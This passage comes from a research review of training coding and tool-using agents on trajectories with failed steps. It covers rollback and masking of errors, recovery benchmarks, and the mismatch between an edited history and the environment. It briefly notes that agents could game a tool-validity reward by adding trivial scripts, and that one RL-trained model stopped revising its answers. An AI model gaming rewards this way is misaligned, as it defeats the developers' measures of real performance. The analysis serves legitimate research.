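| STaR, extended | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, extended | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Pair-SFT improved the change in accuracy between answers by 13 points, from −11.2 to +1.8. Of that gain, 12.2 points came from turning fewer correct answers into wrong ones and only 0.8 from fixing more wrong answers. The extended version stopped changing its answers altogether.

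Kumar and colleagues then tested Pair-SFT on two sets of first answers to the same math problems, a fixed set from the original model and a set from the model as it trained. During training, the model got better at correcting the fixed answers, even on new problems, but substantially worse at correcting its current answers. A programming test with Gemini 1.0 Pro showed a similar contrast. Pair-SFT raised the share of another model's faulty programs that it could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%. On its own programs, a second attempt raised its score by 3.0 points before training but lowered it by 1.8 points afterwards. The two programming tests used different problems, so the math result is cleaner evidence.

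SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. Reinforcement learning alone was not enough, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. SCoRe therefore begins by training the second answer while keeping the first close to the original model's, and later adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. After this training, the model answered 60.0% of mathematics problems correctly on the first try and 64.4% on the second. On the programming problems, accuracy rose by 12.2 points from the first answer to the second.

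These are old models, and unlike a coding agent, they had no traceback to work from. Later work with tools still supports practice on the agent's own errors. Lauffer and colleagues let a 32-billion-parameter student begin each task, then had Claude take over after a random number of turns and finish. A student trained on 961 successful trajectories of this kind and 2,000 ordinary Claude trajectories solved 40.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.0% for a student trained on 3,000 ordinary trajectories.

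*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) trains agents to recover from errors in computer tasks that span several applications. Its results suggest that noticing an error can be harder than fixing it. The training method starts from histories with an artificial error and gives the model increasingly detailed hints about where the error is. With up to 24 tries per history, the model produced 78.4% of the 8,577 recoveries in the training set, and a stronger teacher produced the rest. Yet the same model seldom recovered in a single try on the test tasks. The extra tries explain some of this difference, and the test tasks may also be harder than the artificial ones.

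### Failed steps in the history but not in the loss

A loss mask on failed steps, like the one in *Let It Flow*, leaves the error in the history, so the model learns to write the correction with the error in front of it. In the digit example, the three ways to treat a successful attempt train different things:

| Treatment | Crashed script after the question | Correct script after the question | Correct script after the traceback |
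|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | Trained | Not trained | Trained |
| Loss mask | Not trained | Not trained | Trained |
| Rollback | Not trained | Trained | Not trained |

With the mask, the model still practices recovering from errors, but it loses CLEANER's main benefit, which is seeing the correct script as a first try.

*SWE-Mirror* (2025) fine-tunes coding agents on expert trajectories in three ways: training on every response, deleting the failed turns, or masking them. Masking gave the best results on SWE-bench Verified at every amount of data tested, for both 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. This is evidence for leaving errors in the history, but it doesn't directly test CLEANER, which replaces the failed step with a working one.

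Masking requires a good definition of failure. *SWE-Lego* (2026) searches the terminal's output for error messages and masks the responses that caused them, except when the agent was reproducing a bug or running tests, because it may have been looking for the error. Masking improved its model by more than 2 points.

The effect can also depend on the model. Lauffer and colleagues found that masking the turns the student wrote before Claude took over made no difference to a 7-billion-parameter model. But the 32-billion-parameter student scored 40.0% with the mask and 31.8% without it, which is almost the same as the 31.2% it scored before this training.

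The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar mask for an agent that operates phone apps. Its training trajectories sometimes contain the same action several times in a row because the agent that produced them got stuck or a page was slow to load. The developers keep these repeated steps in the history but do not train the model to produce them. If the agent then goes back or tries another route, that step remains a training target, so the model still learns to get out of a loop.

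The Xiaomi team uses a method close to DAgger for errors that its own model makes. A teacher scores each of the model's actions, takes over for a limited number of steps after several low scores in a row, and then hands control back. The finished agent completed 72.0% of tasks on the team's own benchmark, which runs on real phones, but this score reflects the whole training process, not just the mask.

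These masks all apply to supervised fine-tuning, where a failed step can only be copied or left out. In reinforcement learning, a failed step can also receive a negative advantage, and a mask would remove that penalty along with any undeserved credit. When *SWE-Master* (2026) masked attempts that ran out of time, turns or context, rewards fell steadily and training collapsed. This gives some reason for caution, although the mask covered whole trajectories rather than single steps. An earlier project had found the same mask helpful, and *SWE-Master* attributes the difference to its starting model and harder training data.

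### A mix of edited and unedited trajectories

Xu and colleagues left a random 30% of the 7-billion-parameter model's training trajectories unedited. They wanted the model to learn correct reasoning without losing its ability to debug, and in principle a mix of edited and unedited trajectories trains both.

How much the agent practices recovery depends on how often it still makes errors. If 20% of attempts contain a crash, an ordinary group of 16 attempts includes about three with crashes, while the mix leaves about one. If 5% contain a crash, the mix leaves about one such attempt in every four groups. A fixed share of unedited trajectories therefore gives less practice as the agent improves. A developer could instead keep a fixed number of recoveries per batch, or raise the unedited share over time.

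Xu and colleagues report no results for any other ratio, and they don't measure how often either model recovers from an error. The 7-billion-parameter model outscored its baseline when trained on this mix, but that doesn't show that the 30% preserved anything. They mention the mix only for this model, so the 4-billion-parameter model presumably trained without it. Its scores fell only slightly when the developers turned the rollback off, so it can evidently cope with at least some visible errors.

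CLEANER depends on the agent's ability to recover, because the agent writes the corrections. If the agent lost this ability, more rollbacks would fail and produce fewer corrections. Failed calls stayed rare in the edited trajectories throughout training, which suggests that the agent's ability to fix crashed code did not collapse.

### New attempts with evidence of the failure

*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately trains an agent to recover from errors. The agent submits a patch, a set of code changes meant to fix a bug, and the software tests it. If the patch fails, the software restores the original code and starts a second attempt, with the failed patch and the test output copied into the agent's context. A mask keeps these copies out of the training update.

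Each attempt gets a reward only for its own patch. Otherwise a successful second attempt would also reward the failed first one, which is the credit problem that CLEANER tries to solve by editing. When Liufu and colleagues gave both attempts the final reward, recovery fell from 20.4% to 17.7% in a test with one random seed.

They measure conditional recovery, the share of initially failed tasks that the agent solves on its second attempt. The table compares three versions of Qwen3.5-4B on SWE-bench Verified. The last two columns show recovery when the second attempt includes the evidence and when it starts from scratch:

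| Policy | Solved at first attempt (%) | Solved within two attempts (%) | Recovery with evidence (%) | Recovery from scratch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.9 | 36.3 | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| GRPO | 38.9 | 48.5 | 15.7 | 18.6 |
| FC-SWE | 41.7 | 52.8 | 19.0 | 17.0 |

Evidence of the failure made the second attempt less likely to succeed for both the untrained model and the GRPO model. Only the model trained on such evidence benefited from it. In another comparison, the model made second attempts during training but never saw why the first had failed. When given the evidence at test time, it recovered in only 12.6% of cases, so the extra attempts do not explain FC-SWE's advantage.

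However, the GRPO model recovered in 18.6% of cases when it started again, almost as often as the FC-SWE model did with evidence. FC-SWE's remaining failures may be harder, because it solves more tasks at the first attempt, but hiding the failure is a serious alternative to training on it. The test output also comes from the benchmark's own tests, which a developer would rarely have in real use. Since the software restores the code before each new attempt, the agent never has to repair its own damage.

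### Do fewer errors make recovery matter less?

Xu and colleagues want their model to learn correct reasoning "rather than error-recovery loops". On this view, a developer should spend training on getting the step right the first time, since an agent that seldom makes mistakes seldom needs to recover. The argument has force, and simple arithmetic shows how far it goes. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt contains an error, $s$ the success rate without an error and $r$ the success rate after one. The overall success rate is

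$$(1-p)\,s + p\,r = s - p\,(s-r)$$

so errors cost $p\,(s-r)$. Suppose $s = 0.9$, $r = 0.6$ and $p = 0.3$, which gives a cost of 0.09. If training on clean histories lowered $r$ to 0.4, the agent would still do better overall as long as $p$ fell below 0.18. A method can therefore damage recovery and remain worthwhile.

The argument is weaker for long tasks. With an error rate of 1% per step, 39% of 50-step attempts contain at least one error, compared with 87% of 200-step attempts. Better first tries also will not prevent problems that the agent does not cause. The Xiaomi team lists 14 types of abnormal state that its phone agent may encounter, including expired logins, permission prompts and network errors.

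In robotics, a policy that rarely fails may still recover poorly when it does. For *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 situations in which robot policies had failed in simulation, for example by knocking over a bowl, and tested whether policies could still complete the task. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97.6% of standard tasks that test spatial understanding but recovered from only 15.6% of the corresponding failures. After training that also included human demonstrations of recovery, the same policy still recovered in only 17.8% of cases. The gap between success and recovery may be smaller for coding agents, because these situations were selected for being ones where policies had failed, and because a robot gets no error message.

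None of these results shows whether training on clean histories makes recovery worse. To find out, one could train two agents from the same starting model, one with the rollback and one without, and test both with the rollback off. The test should record how often each agent makes an error and how often it still completes the task afterwards. These two rates, together with the success rate on error-free attempts, would show whether the gain from fewer errors outweighs any loss in recovery.

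The better agent's remaining errors may be harder, however, so both agents should also continue from the same set of failed histories, drawn equally from each. This shared set would not be enough by itself, because Pair-SFT got better at correcting a fixed set of mistakes but worse at correcting its own. If the rollback agent made fewer errors and recovered equally well on both tests, the case for keeping errors in its training data would be weak. If it recovered less well, the 30% of unedited trajectories would become important, and other ratios would be worth testing. Xu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model in two days on a single machine with four GPUs, so comparing five ratios would take about ten days.

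## When a failed step is deleted but its effects remain

The crashed script in the digit question changed nothing, so a history without it still matches the state of the interpreter. But a script can also overwrite a file before it crashes, and a calendar request can time out after the service has booked the meeting. If the software deletes such a step from the history, the file stays overwritten and the meeting stays booked, so the agent continues in an environment that its history no longer describes.

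Two studies from November 2026 seem to disagree about whether to clean an agent's history. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) finds that failed steps in the history make an agent less likely to succeed, and that deleting them helps. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026), from Salesforce, finds that correcting the history can make an agent do worse than not editing the history. Both studies edit an agent's history while it works, and neither trains a model on the edited version, so their lessons for rewriting training data are partly inference.

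### The cost of keeping failed steps

Wang and colleagues measure how much of a history consists of failures. Their error token density (ETD) is

$$\text{ETD}(\tau) = \frac{|\tau_{\text{err}}|}{|\tau|}$$

where $|\tau_{\text{err}}|$ is the number of tokens in failed actions and the resulting error messages, and $|\tau|$ is the number of tokens in the whole history. Failures here are malformed calls, exceptions and actions that the environment rejects. A script that runs but gives a wrong answer, as in attempt 3 at the digit question, does not count.

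On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of attempts with an ETD of zero. The success rate was between 11.7% and 16.7% when failures took up less than 40% of the history, and 6.7% when they took up more. The failures may not have caused the low success rates, because hard tasks produce more errors and are also harder to finish, and an agent that is already stuck may repeat invalid actions until it runs out of turns.

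To isolate the effect of the text, Wang and colleagues interrupt attempts a quarter or half of the way through and continue each one from the same environment state, with the same number of actions left. They vary only the history. In some versions they insert one to three invalid actions with their error messages, and in others the same number of neutral turns with the same number of tokens. They also take histories that already contain failures and delete the most recent one or two. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with continuing from the unedited history:

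| Edit | Turns | After a quarter | After half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert failures | 1 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| | 2 | −5.7 | −6.0 |
| | 3 | −8.2 | −8.8 |
| Insert neutral turns | 1 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| | 2 | −3.8 | −3.0 |
| | 3 | −5.6 | −5.9 |
| Delete failures | 1 | +2.5 | +2.0 |
| | 2 | +20.0 | +13.6 |

Inserting failures lowers the score by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than inserting neutral turns of the same length, and this difference is due to their content. Much of the loss comes from adding text of any kind. With three inserted turns, neutral text alone accounts for about two thirds of it. Two more runs of the quarter-way tests gave nearly the same numbers, but they used the same tasks, so they do not show how much the effect varies from task to task.

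The gains from deletion are harder to interpret. Deleting a failure also shortens the history, and no test deletes neutral text for comparison. The histories with two deletions are also a different set from those with one, so the jump in gains from about 2 points to between 14 and 20 may reflect differences between the attempts. Some agents in the two-deletion set may have been stuck in a loop, where a cleaner history would help most.

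The measured effects are much smaller than the gaps in success between ordinary attempts with and without errors. Across five models on ALFWorld, attempts with an error succeeded 17 to 50 percentage points less often. For Qwen3-8B the gap was 32 points, while inserting one failure lowered success by less than 5 points. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the tasks on which errors occur, so cleaning histories would not eliminate it entirely.

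Failure text may do harm partly because models copy it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and compared the probability they gave a faulty call before and after the call and its error message appeared in the history. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase came from the text of the call itself, regardless of the message that followed.

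In Gumaan's tests with a working agent, deletion made repetition worse. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the share of failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure rose from 31% to 80%, and success did not improve. The model always chose the most likely token, so it wrote the same call whenever it saw the same history. Gumaan's harness deleted every failure, whereas Wang and colleagues deleted failures once and then let the agent see any new ones. CLEANER avoids the loop because the agent can see its error while it writes the correction.

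### Rewarding trajectories with fewer failed calls

Wang and colleagues do not go on to edit training histories. They train the agent to make fewer failed calls in the first place, with a method called Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping (TFAS). It gives each trajectory a second score, the share of its tool calls that were valid and ran:

$$R^{\text{tool}}(\tau) = \frac{\text{valid tool calls in } \tau}{\text{all tool calls in } \tau}$$

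A trajectory without tool calls scores 0. The method normalises this score within the group, just as GRPO normalises the outcome reward, and mixes the two advantages:

$$A = (1-\lambda)\,A^{\text{acc}} + \lambda\,A^{\text{tool}}$$

Here $A^{\text{acc}}$ is the ordinary advantage from the outcome reward, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the tool score.

In the digit question, attempts 1 and 3 made one call each, which ran, so their tool scores are 1. Attempts 2 and 4 made two calls each, one of which crashed, so their scores are 0.5. The tool advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1, and the outcome advantages were +1, +1, −1 and −1. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the mixed advantages are +1, 0, 0 and −1. The update no longer reinforces the crashed script in attempt 2, but it also stops reinforcing the successful correction. It also no longer discourages attempt 3, which got the wrong answer with a script that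 ran. With $\lambda = 0.17$, the value Wang and colleagues use on ALFWorld, the advantages are +1, +0.66, −0.66 and −1, which keeps most of the outcome signal.

The second score also helps when all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, because the tool advantages are still higher for attempts with fewer failed calls.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with two sizes of model in each of three settings. In ReTool, the model solves competition mathematics with Python. In OpenThinkImg, it answers questions about charts with image tools. The third setting is ALFWorld. The table gives accuracy and the average ETD, both in percent:

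| Setting | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, outcome reward only | Accuracy, TFAS | ETD, outcome reward only | ETD, TFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReTool, 4B | 47.9 | 50.4 | 54.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| ReTool, 8B | 51.3 | 55.1 | 58.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| OpenThinkImg, 4B | 42.4 | 44.3 | 49.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| OpenThinkImg, 8B | 48.8 | 49.2 | 52.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| ALFWorld, 4B | 17.9 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 23.7 | 10.1 |
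| ALFWorld, 8B | 31.4 | 31.2 | 41.2 | 8.7 | 2.8 |

TFAS has the highest accuracy and the lowest ETD in every setting. Adding the tool score to the outcome reward before normalising, instead of mixing the advantages afterwards, gave smaller gains. The largest improvement is for Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, from 31.2% to 41.2%. Three training runs gave similar averages, 31.2% without TFAS and 41.4% with it. However, the comparison model started at 31.4%, so it had not improved in its 23 training steps. The GRPO baseline in *TrajEvolve* reached 78.1% on ALFWorld with a much smaller model, so TFAS might add less to a longer or better-tuned run.

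Less failure text can explain only part of the ALFWorld gain. With TFAS, the share of attempts containing an error fell from 18.3% to 15.8%, and success in those attempts rose from 21.0% to 52.4%. The overall accuracies imply that success in error-free attempts also rose, from about 33% to 39%. Error-free attempts contributed nearly half of the ten-point gain, although their histories had no failure text to remove. Most of the other half came from attempts that still contained errors. In these attempts, failures made up almost half of the history under ordinary training but less than a fifth under TFAS, so the agent seems to have stopped repeating invalid actions. That part of the gain fits the idea that failure text hurts performance. It also suggests that training an agent to avoid errors need not damage its ability to recover from them, although the remaining errors may have been easier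 to recover from.

Agents could game the tool score by adding trivial scripts, the kind of reward hacking that Shang and colleagues feared from rewarding clean execution. Wang and colleagues do not report how many calls their agents made. Still, TFAS has a clear advantage over rewriting because the policy generated every action in the same context used to train it, and the history stays accurate even if failed calls changed the environment.

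### A corrected history and an uncorrected environment

Pakhomov and colleagues study failures that last. In AgentCE-Bench, their first benchmark, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up information with tools and committing a value to each slot. They took 319 attempts, each saved two thirds of the way through, in which the agent had committed a wrong value and the tool had accepted it. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from the saved state for up to 24 steps. The recovery score is the share of the next three slots still needing a correct value that hold one at the end.

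The wrong value stays in the environment in all four versions of the experiment, and only the history changes:

| Version | Edit to the history | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None, apart from padding | 50.1 |
| Falsified | The wrong call and the tool's reply become the correct ones | 43.7 |
| Truthful note | A message at the end identifies the wrong call and gives the correct value | 65.8 |
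| Neutral note | A message of the same length gives no information | 50.6 |

The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 points over the neutral note. The falsified history lowered it by 6.4 points compared with the original (95% interval 4.0 to 8.9). Both edits showed the agent the correct value, so an agent that simply copied values from its history should have done better with the falsified version than with the original. Perhaps it did worse because it had no reason to return to a slot that looked finished. This doesn't explain the 4.1 points of the drop that came from the other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part.

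Unlike the falsified call, the note is true, but it also comes from the user, leaves the wrong call visible and indicates that something remains to be done. The experiment therefore can't show that truth alone accounts for the 22-point difference between the two effects. The comparison between the falsified and original histories matters more for rewriting, and it doesn't involve the note.

Software that manages histories could rarely write such a note, because it would have to know the correct value. In a separate set of runs, a note that identified the wrong call without giving a replacement raised recovery by only 1.6 points over a neutral note, and the interval included zero. A note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the original history, so most of the benefit came from supplying that value.

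Another set of runs comes closest to testing a rollback with and without a repair to the environment. When the environment still held the wrong value, rewriting the history lowered recovery by 5.5 points. When Pakhomov and colleagues had also corrected the environment, rewriting lowered it by 1.6 points, which is not clearly different from zero. The difference of 3.9 points has an interval from 0.6 to 7.2, so the repair probably helps, though by an uncertain amount. The two models also behaved differently. GPT-5.5 lost 5.5 points from the rewriting even in the repaired environment, so a rewritten history can be harmful for reasons other than a mismatch with the environment.

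### Crossing the receipt with the database

The second experiment changes the environment as well as the history. It uses AppWorld, where an agent writes Python to operate simulated everyday apps such as email. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped 65 attempts at different tasks just after the agent's first successful change to the apps' database. They then varied the receipt, meaning the app's reply to that change. The agent saw either the original success message or an error stating that the operation had not taken effect. Independently, they set the database to its state before or after the change. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 went on to complete:

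| | Success receipt | Failure receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Change absent from the database | 28.46 | 45.38 |
| Change present in the database | 48.85 | 38.46 |

The agents did better when the receipt matched the database. A success receipt cost 17 points when the change was absent and gained 10 when it was present. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

$$(48.85 - 38.46) - (28.46 - 45.38) = 27.31$$

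Its 97.5% interval runs from 14 to 42 points. The agents' actions show the mechanism. After a false success receipt, an agent can continue without a change that the task needs, and after a false failure receipt, it may make the change twice. In the 40 tasks where the change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical second row in 51% of attempts after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 19% and 11%.

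Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models. The interaction was positive at the 97.5% level in six of the eight models and at the 95% level in seven. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which often repeated the request regardless of the receipt. The size of the interaction is less certain than its direction, with estimates for the other seven models ranging from 15 to 62 points.

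The receipts differ in content as well as accuracy. The failure message includes an explicit statement that no data changed, while the success message sometimes contains an identifier that the agent could use later. A vaguer error message might have led to fewer duplicate rows. Pakhomov and colleagues created the mismatch themselves. All 72 successful changes in the original AppWorld attempts had reached the database, so the experiment measures the harm from a mismatch but not how often one occurs. Every model also had to continue in a fresh Python interpreter, and all but GPT-5.5 took over an attempt that another model had begun.

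Neither AppWorld nor AgentCE-Bench tests deleting a step whose effect remains. The closest case is a tool reporting failure even though the change was made, since the agent then has reason to believe that the change is still needed. Deletion could do less harm than such an error message, because the history would not contain a false report, but it could also do more, because an error message at least gives the agent a reason to check.

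### Which edits leave a true history

The two studies are compatible because the failures they examined had different effects. A rejected action in ALFWorld moves nothing, and the failures that Wang and colleagues inserted all left the environment unchanged. Deleting such a step removes distracting text and leaves an accurate account of the household. In the Salesforce experiments, the step had changed the grid or the database, or should have, so the edit misled the agent about their current state.

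The condition for a safe edit follows from this. Let $s$ be the state of the environment before the failed step, and $T_c(s)$ its state after the agent runs code $c$. After a crash and a correction $c'$, the environment is in state $T_{c'}(T_c(s))$. A history that contains only the correction implies the state $T_{c'}(s)$. The edited history is true if the two agree:

$$T_{c'}(T_c(s)) = T_{c'}(s)$$

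In practice they only need to agree on whatever later steps or the final check depend on, so a leftover temporary file that nobody opens does no harm. The correction's output must also be the same in both cases, because it stays in the history. The table applies the condition to some common cases:

| Left behind by the failed step | Correction | History with only the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any | True |
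| A half-written file | Writes the whole file again | True |
| A list with every number doubled | Doubles the numbers again | False, because the numbers are now four times the originals |
| A list with every number doubled | Only prints the total | False, because no step in the history doubles the numbers |
| Two of three emails sent | Sends all three | False, because two people received the email twice |
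| Any change that the software undoes before the correction runs | Any | True |

Replacing an error message with a success message without running anything makes the history false whenever the step should have changed something. In the AppWorld case, the history contains a success receipt, but the database did not change.

The doubled list could easily occur in an interpreter that keeps its variables between calls. Suppose `counts` holds 1, 2 and 3, and the agent has to double each number and print the total:

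```python
counts = [2 * n for n in counts]
print("Total: " + sum(counts))
```

The first line runs and changes `counts` to 2, 4 and 6, but the second crashes because Python cannot join text to a number. If the agent fixes the second line and reruns both, the script prints 24 instead of 12, and a rollback would record a correct script with a wrong output. If the agent runs only the repaired second line, it gets the correct answer, 12, but a rollback would record a script that doubles nothing, with an output it could not have produced from the history shown.

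Some agents use interpreters of this kind. Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *I-PTC*, describe one that runs code statement by statement and keeps the results of every statement before the crash, so the agent doesn't have to repeat finished work. They acknowledge that hidden variables confuse people who use notebooks, but consider this less of a problem for agents, because every piece of code and every error stays in the agent's history. Deleting failed steps from that history would remove this safeguard.

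People who work in notebooks know this problem. One participant in *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) ran a loop that failed on its second iteration. When they reran it to reproduce the error, it failed on the first iteration because the earlier run had already changed the data. *CRANE-LLM* (2026) describes a similar case in machine learning, where a training run crashes partway and the next run starts from partly updated model parameters, which can corrupt the results without an error message.

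CLEANER probably avoids most of this. Xu and colleagues use the interpreter from Shang and colleagues, which takes a complete script and an input and returns the printed output. This suggests each call starts afresh, so variables from a crashed script would not survive. Files might survive, though the paper does not discuss leftover effects. Scripts for mathematics problems seldom need to write files, so most of the edited histories should be true. Using the same rollback with an interpreter that keeps variables between calls would require an extra check.

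Databases and email offer less protection. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which leaves no changes behind if it fails. But an agent's script may make several separate changes and fail after the second. The environment builders in *HERA* (2026) check whether failed calls leave unintended or partial changes. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always shorten an agent's context but can only partly undo what the agent did. It sorts actions by whether they change nothing, can be undone exactly or cannot reasonably be undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that no mechanism inside the agent can repair irreversible effects, such as those of payments and deletions.

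### From edited histories in use to edited training data

The Salesforce result applies fairly directly to the attempts that CLEANER collects. After a rollback, the agent continues from the edited history in the same environment, much as the models on AgentCE-Bench did. If the crashed script had lasting effects, some attempts would probably go wrong for reasons the agent cannot see, and their rewards would fall.

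The following effects on training are inferred. If the agent reruns both lines of the list script and answers 24, the attempt fails, and the update makes a correct script less probable. If it runs only the second line and answers 12, the attempt succeeds, and the update makes a script that skips the doubling more probable. Recomputing the script's probability under the edited history, as CLEANER does, cannot fix either case, because that probability concerns what the policy would write and the error is in what the environment would return.

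Some training evidence suggests that agents learn from histories whether their environment keeps variables between turns. In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on trajectories from an interpreter that keeps variables between turns, and another on the same tasks with an interpreter that clears them. In the main task, the agent inspects items and chooses a valuable set within a weight limit. The first model achieved 77% of the best possible value with an interpreter that kept variables and 61% with one that cleared them, where it also used 4.4 times as many tokens. When each turn allowed 25 tool calls instead of 80, the scores were 66% and 7%. The model kept relying on variables that no longer existed, even though the prompt told it which kind of interpreter it had. These results, from 25 test tasks, show that a model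 can learn a wrong assumption about stored variables from its training data. They don't show how many false histories that would take, because every training trajectory was true of its own interpreter.

The safest edit restores the environment along with the history. *AgentRewind* (2026) saves the two together so that they still match when the agent returns to an earlier point. In Yu, Yao and colleagues' *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent also keeps general lessons from the abandoned steps, while the software drops statements about the environment that the restoration has made false. Both methods are for agents in use, whereas *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) combines restoring the environment with reinforcement learning. CLEANER could do the equivalent by restoring the sandbox after a crash and rerunning the accepted correction before recording its output. The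 correction that only prints the total would then give 6, and the software would record that real result.

Undoing a failed step's effects is easier in training than in deployment, because training environments usually simulate emails and payments. If the software undoes every failed step during training, the edited histories are all accurate, but the agent never practises dealing with a half-finished change. In deployment, it may have to find out which of three emails went out before it tries again. Where failed steps often have lasting effects, a developer could leave those steps in the history and roll back only the failures that changed nothing.

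## Histories shortened or reformatted before the update

An agent's history can also change between the rollout and the update without anyone trying to clean it. A harness may shorten a long history before the agent's next turn, while the training software scores that turn against the full record. The software may also rebuild the record from plain text and produce different tokens. Either way, the agent acts on one version of its history and the update uses another, the same action mismatch that a rollback creates.

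### Acting on a short history, training on the full one

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so harnesses for long tasks often drop or summarise old turns. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, analyse what happens when the training software joins all the turns back together. Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the full history before turn $k$, and $\phi(\bar{x}_k)$ the shortened version that the agent saw. For a token $a$ in that turn, the software computes $\rho^{\text{flat}}$ when it should compute $\rho^{\text{true}}$:

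$$\rho^{\text{flat}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid \bar{x}_k)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a \mid \phi(\bar{x}_k))}, \qquad \rho^{\text{true}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid \phi(\bar{x}_k))}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a \mid \phi(\bar{x}_k))}$$

The numerator and denominator of $\rho^{\text{flat}}$ refer to different histories, so the ratio can be far from 1 before any training has happened.

Suppose a coding agent reads a configuration file in turn 2 and learns that a server uses port 8443. By turn 12 the harness has dropped turn 2, and the agent needs the port again. It can reopen the file or guess. The table treats each choice as a single token and clips the ratio at 0.8 and 1.2. The last two columns give the update as a multiple of the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid \bar{x}_k)$:

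| Action | Probability without turn 2 | Probability with turn 2 | Ratio at the start | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen the file | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Write 8443 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

If the histories matched, the ratio would be 1, and both actions would get an update of +1 when the attempt succeeds and −1 when it fails. Because they don't match, reopening the file gets almost no credit when the attempt succeeds, and writing the correct port gets none. When the attempt fails for some other reason, writing the correct port gets four times the normal penalty. This penalty can grow very large because the clipped objective has no upper limit on the ratio when the advantage is negative.

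Li, Cao and colleagues also describe software that recomputes the denominator under the full history. As in CLEANER, the ratio then starts at 1, which hides the problem. The update trains the agent to reopen the file even though the port number is already in its history.

They measured the gap while training Qwen3-8B to use a calculator and web search. For each batch, they divided each token's training probability by its rollout probability and took the geometric mean of these ratios. Under GRPO, the mean started at about 0.89 on mathematics and rose to 0.97 after 30 steps. On factual questions, it started at about 0.80 and had only reached 0.83 after 14 steps. At a mean of 0.89, a passage of 100 tokens is about 100,000 times less likely under the full history.

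### Storing what the agent saw

*RTPO* (Reverse-Turn Policy Optimization) saves the exact context of each turn, including any cuts or summaries, along with the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote. The update uses that same context in the numerator and denominator of the probability ratio and trains only on that turn's output. With this method, the mean ratio stayed at 1.0 throughout training.

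RTPO also changes how turns get credit. It starts from the last turn of an attempt, restores the environment to its state before that turn, and has the policy try several continuations. It compares these, updates the policy, and moves back one turn. The continuations in each comparison therefore share the same history, and the newly updated policy writes all the later turns.

On eight benchmarks of mathematics and factual questions, RTPO averaged 61.7, which is 8.0 points higher than GRPO's 53.7. The 21.5% lead that Li, Cao and colleagues report is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the untrained model. SeeUPO, an earlier method that also updates turns in reverse order but scores them under the full history, averaged 57.7.

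In another of their tests, every method saw the full history during the rollout, so none had a mismatch. On the four mathematics benchmarks that both tests share, RTPO led SeeUPO by 4.7 points with shortened histories and by 2.8 points with full ones. Matching the contexts may therefore account for about two points of the lead, but chance results on two or three AIME problems could produce a difference of that size.

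Full histories also raised both methods' averages by more than 25 points. RTPO had no mismatch in either test, so its improvement must have another cause, most likely that the agent could see more. Shortening the history seems to have hurt these agents far more than the faulty ratio did.

When exact contexts are stored, an attempt can't always become one continuous training record, because a later prompt may not contain the earlier ones word for word. In the coding-agent runs in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), only 36% of attempts stayed in one piece, and the average attempt produced 2.4 records. Splitting attempts this way can distort the group average. Suppose one attempt succeeds and becomes three records, while another fails and remains a single record. The average reward is 1/2 per attempt but 3/4 per record. If the average is taken per record, the success is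 only 0.25 above the mean and the failure is 0.75 below it, simply because of how the software split the text. He and colleagues recommend averaging over attempts, although some training frameworks average over records.

### Training an agent on its own summaries

Compaction replaces a long history with a summary so that the agent can continue. It creates no action mismatch if the update also uses the compacted history. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) train coding agents this way in *CompactionRL*, and the developers of the open model GLM-5.2 have adopted the method.

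When fewer than 10,240 tokens of the context budget remain, the software prompts the policy to summarise the goal, the work so far, any unresolved errors and the next steps. The agent then resumes from a new context that contains the original system prompt, the summary and usually the last two turns word for word. This can happen up to three times per attempt.

Each stretch of work between compactions becomes a training record, and so does each summary. Each token's importance ratio uses the context in which the policy wrote that token. The policy wrote the summary in reply to the long history, so the update can train on it like any other action. Every record from an attempt gets that attempt's final reward.

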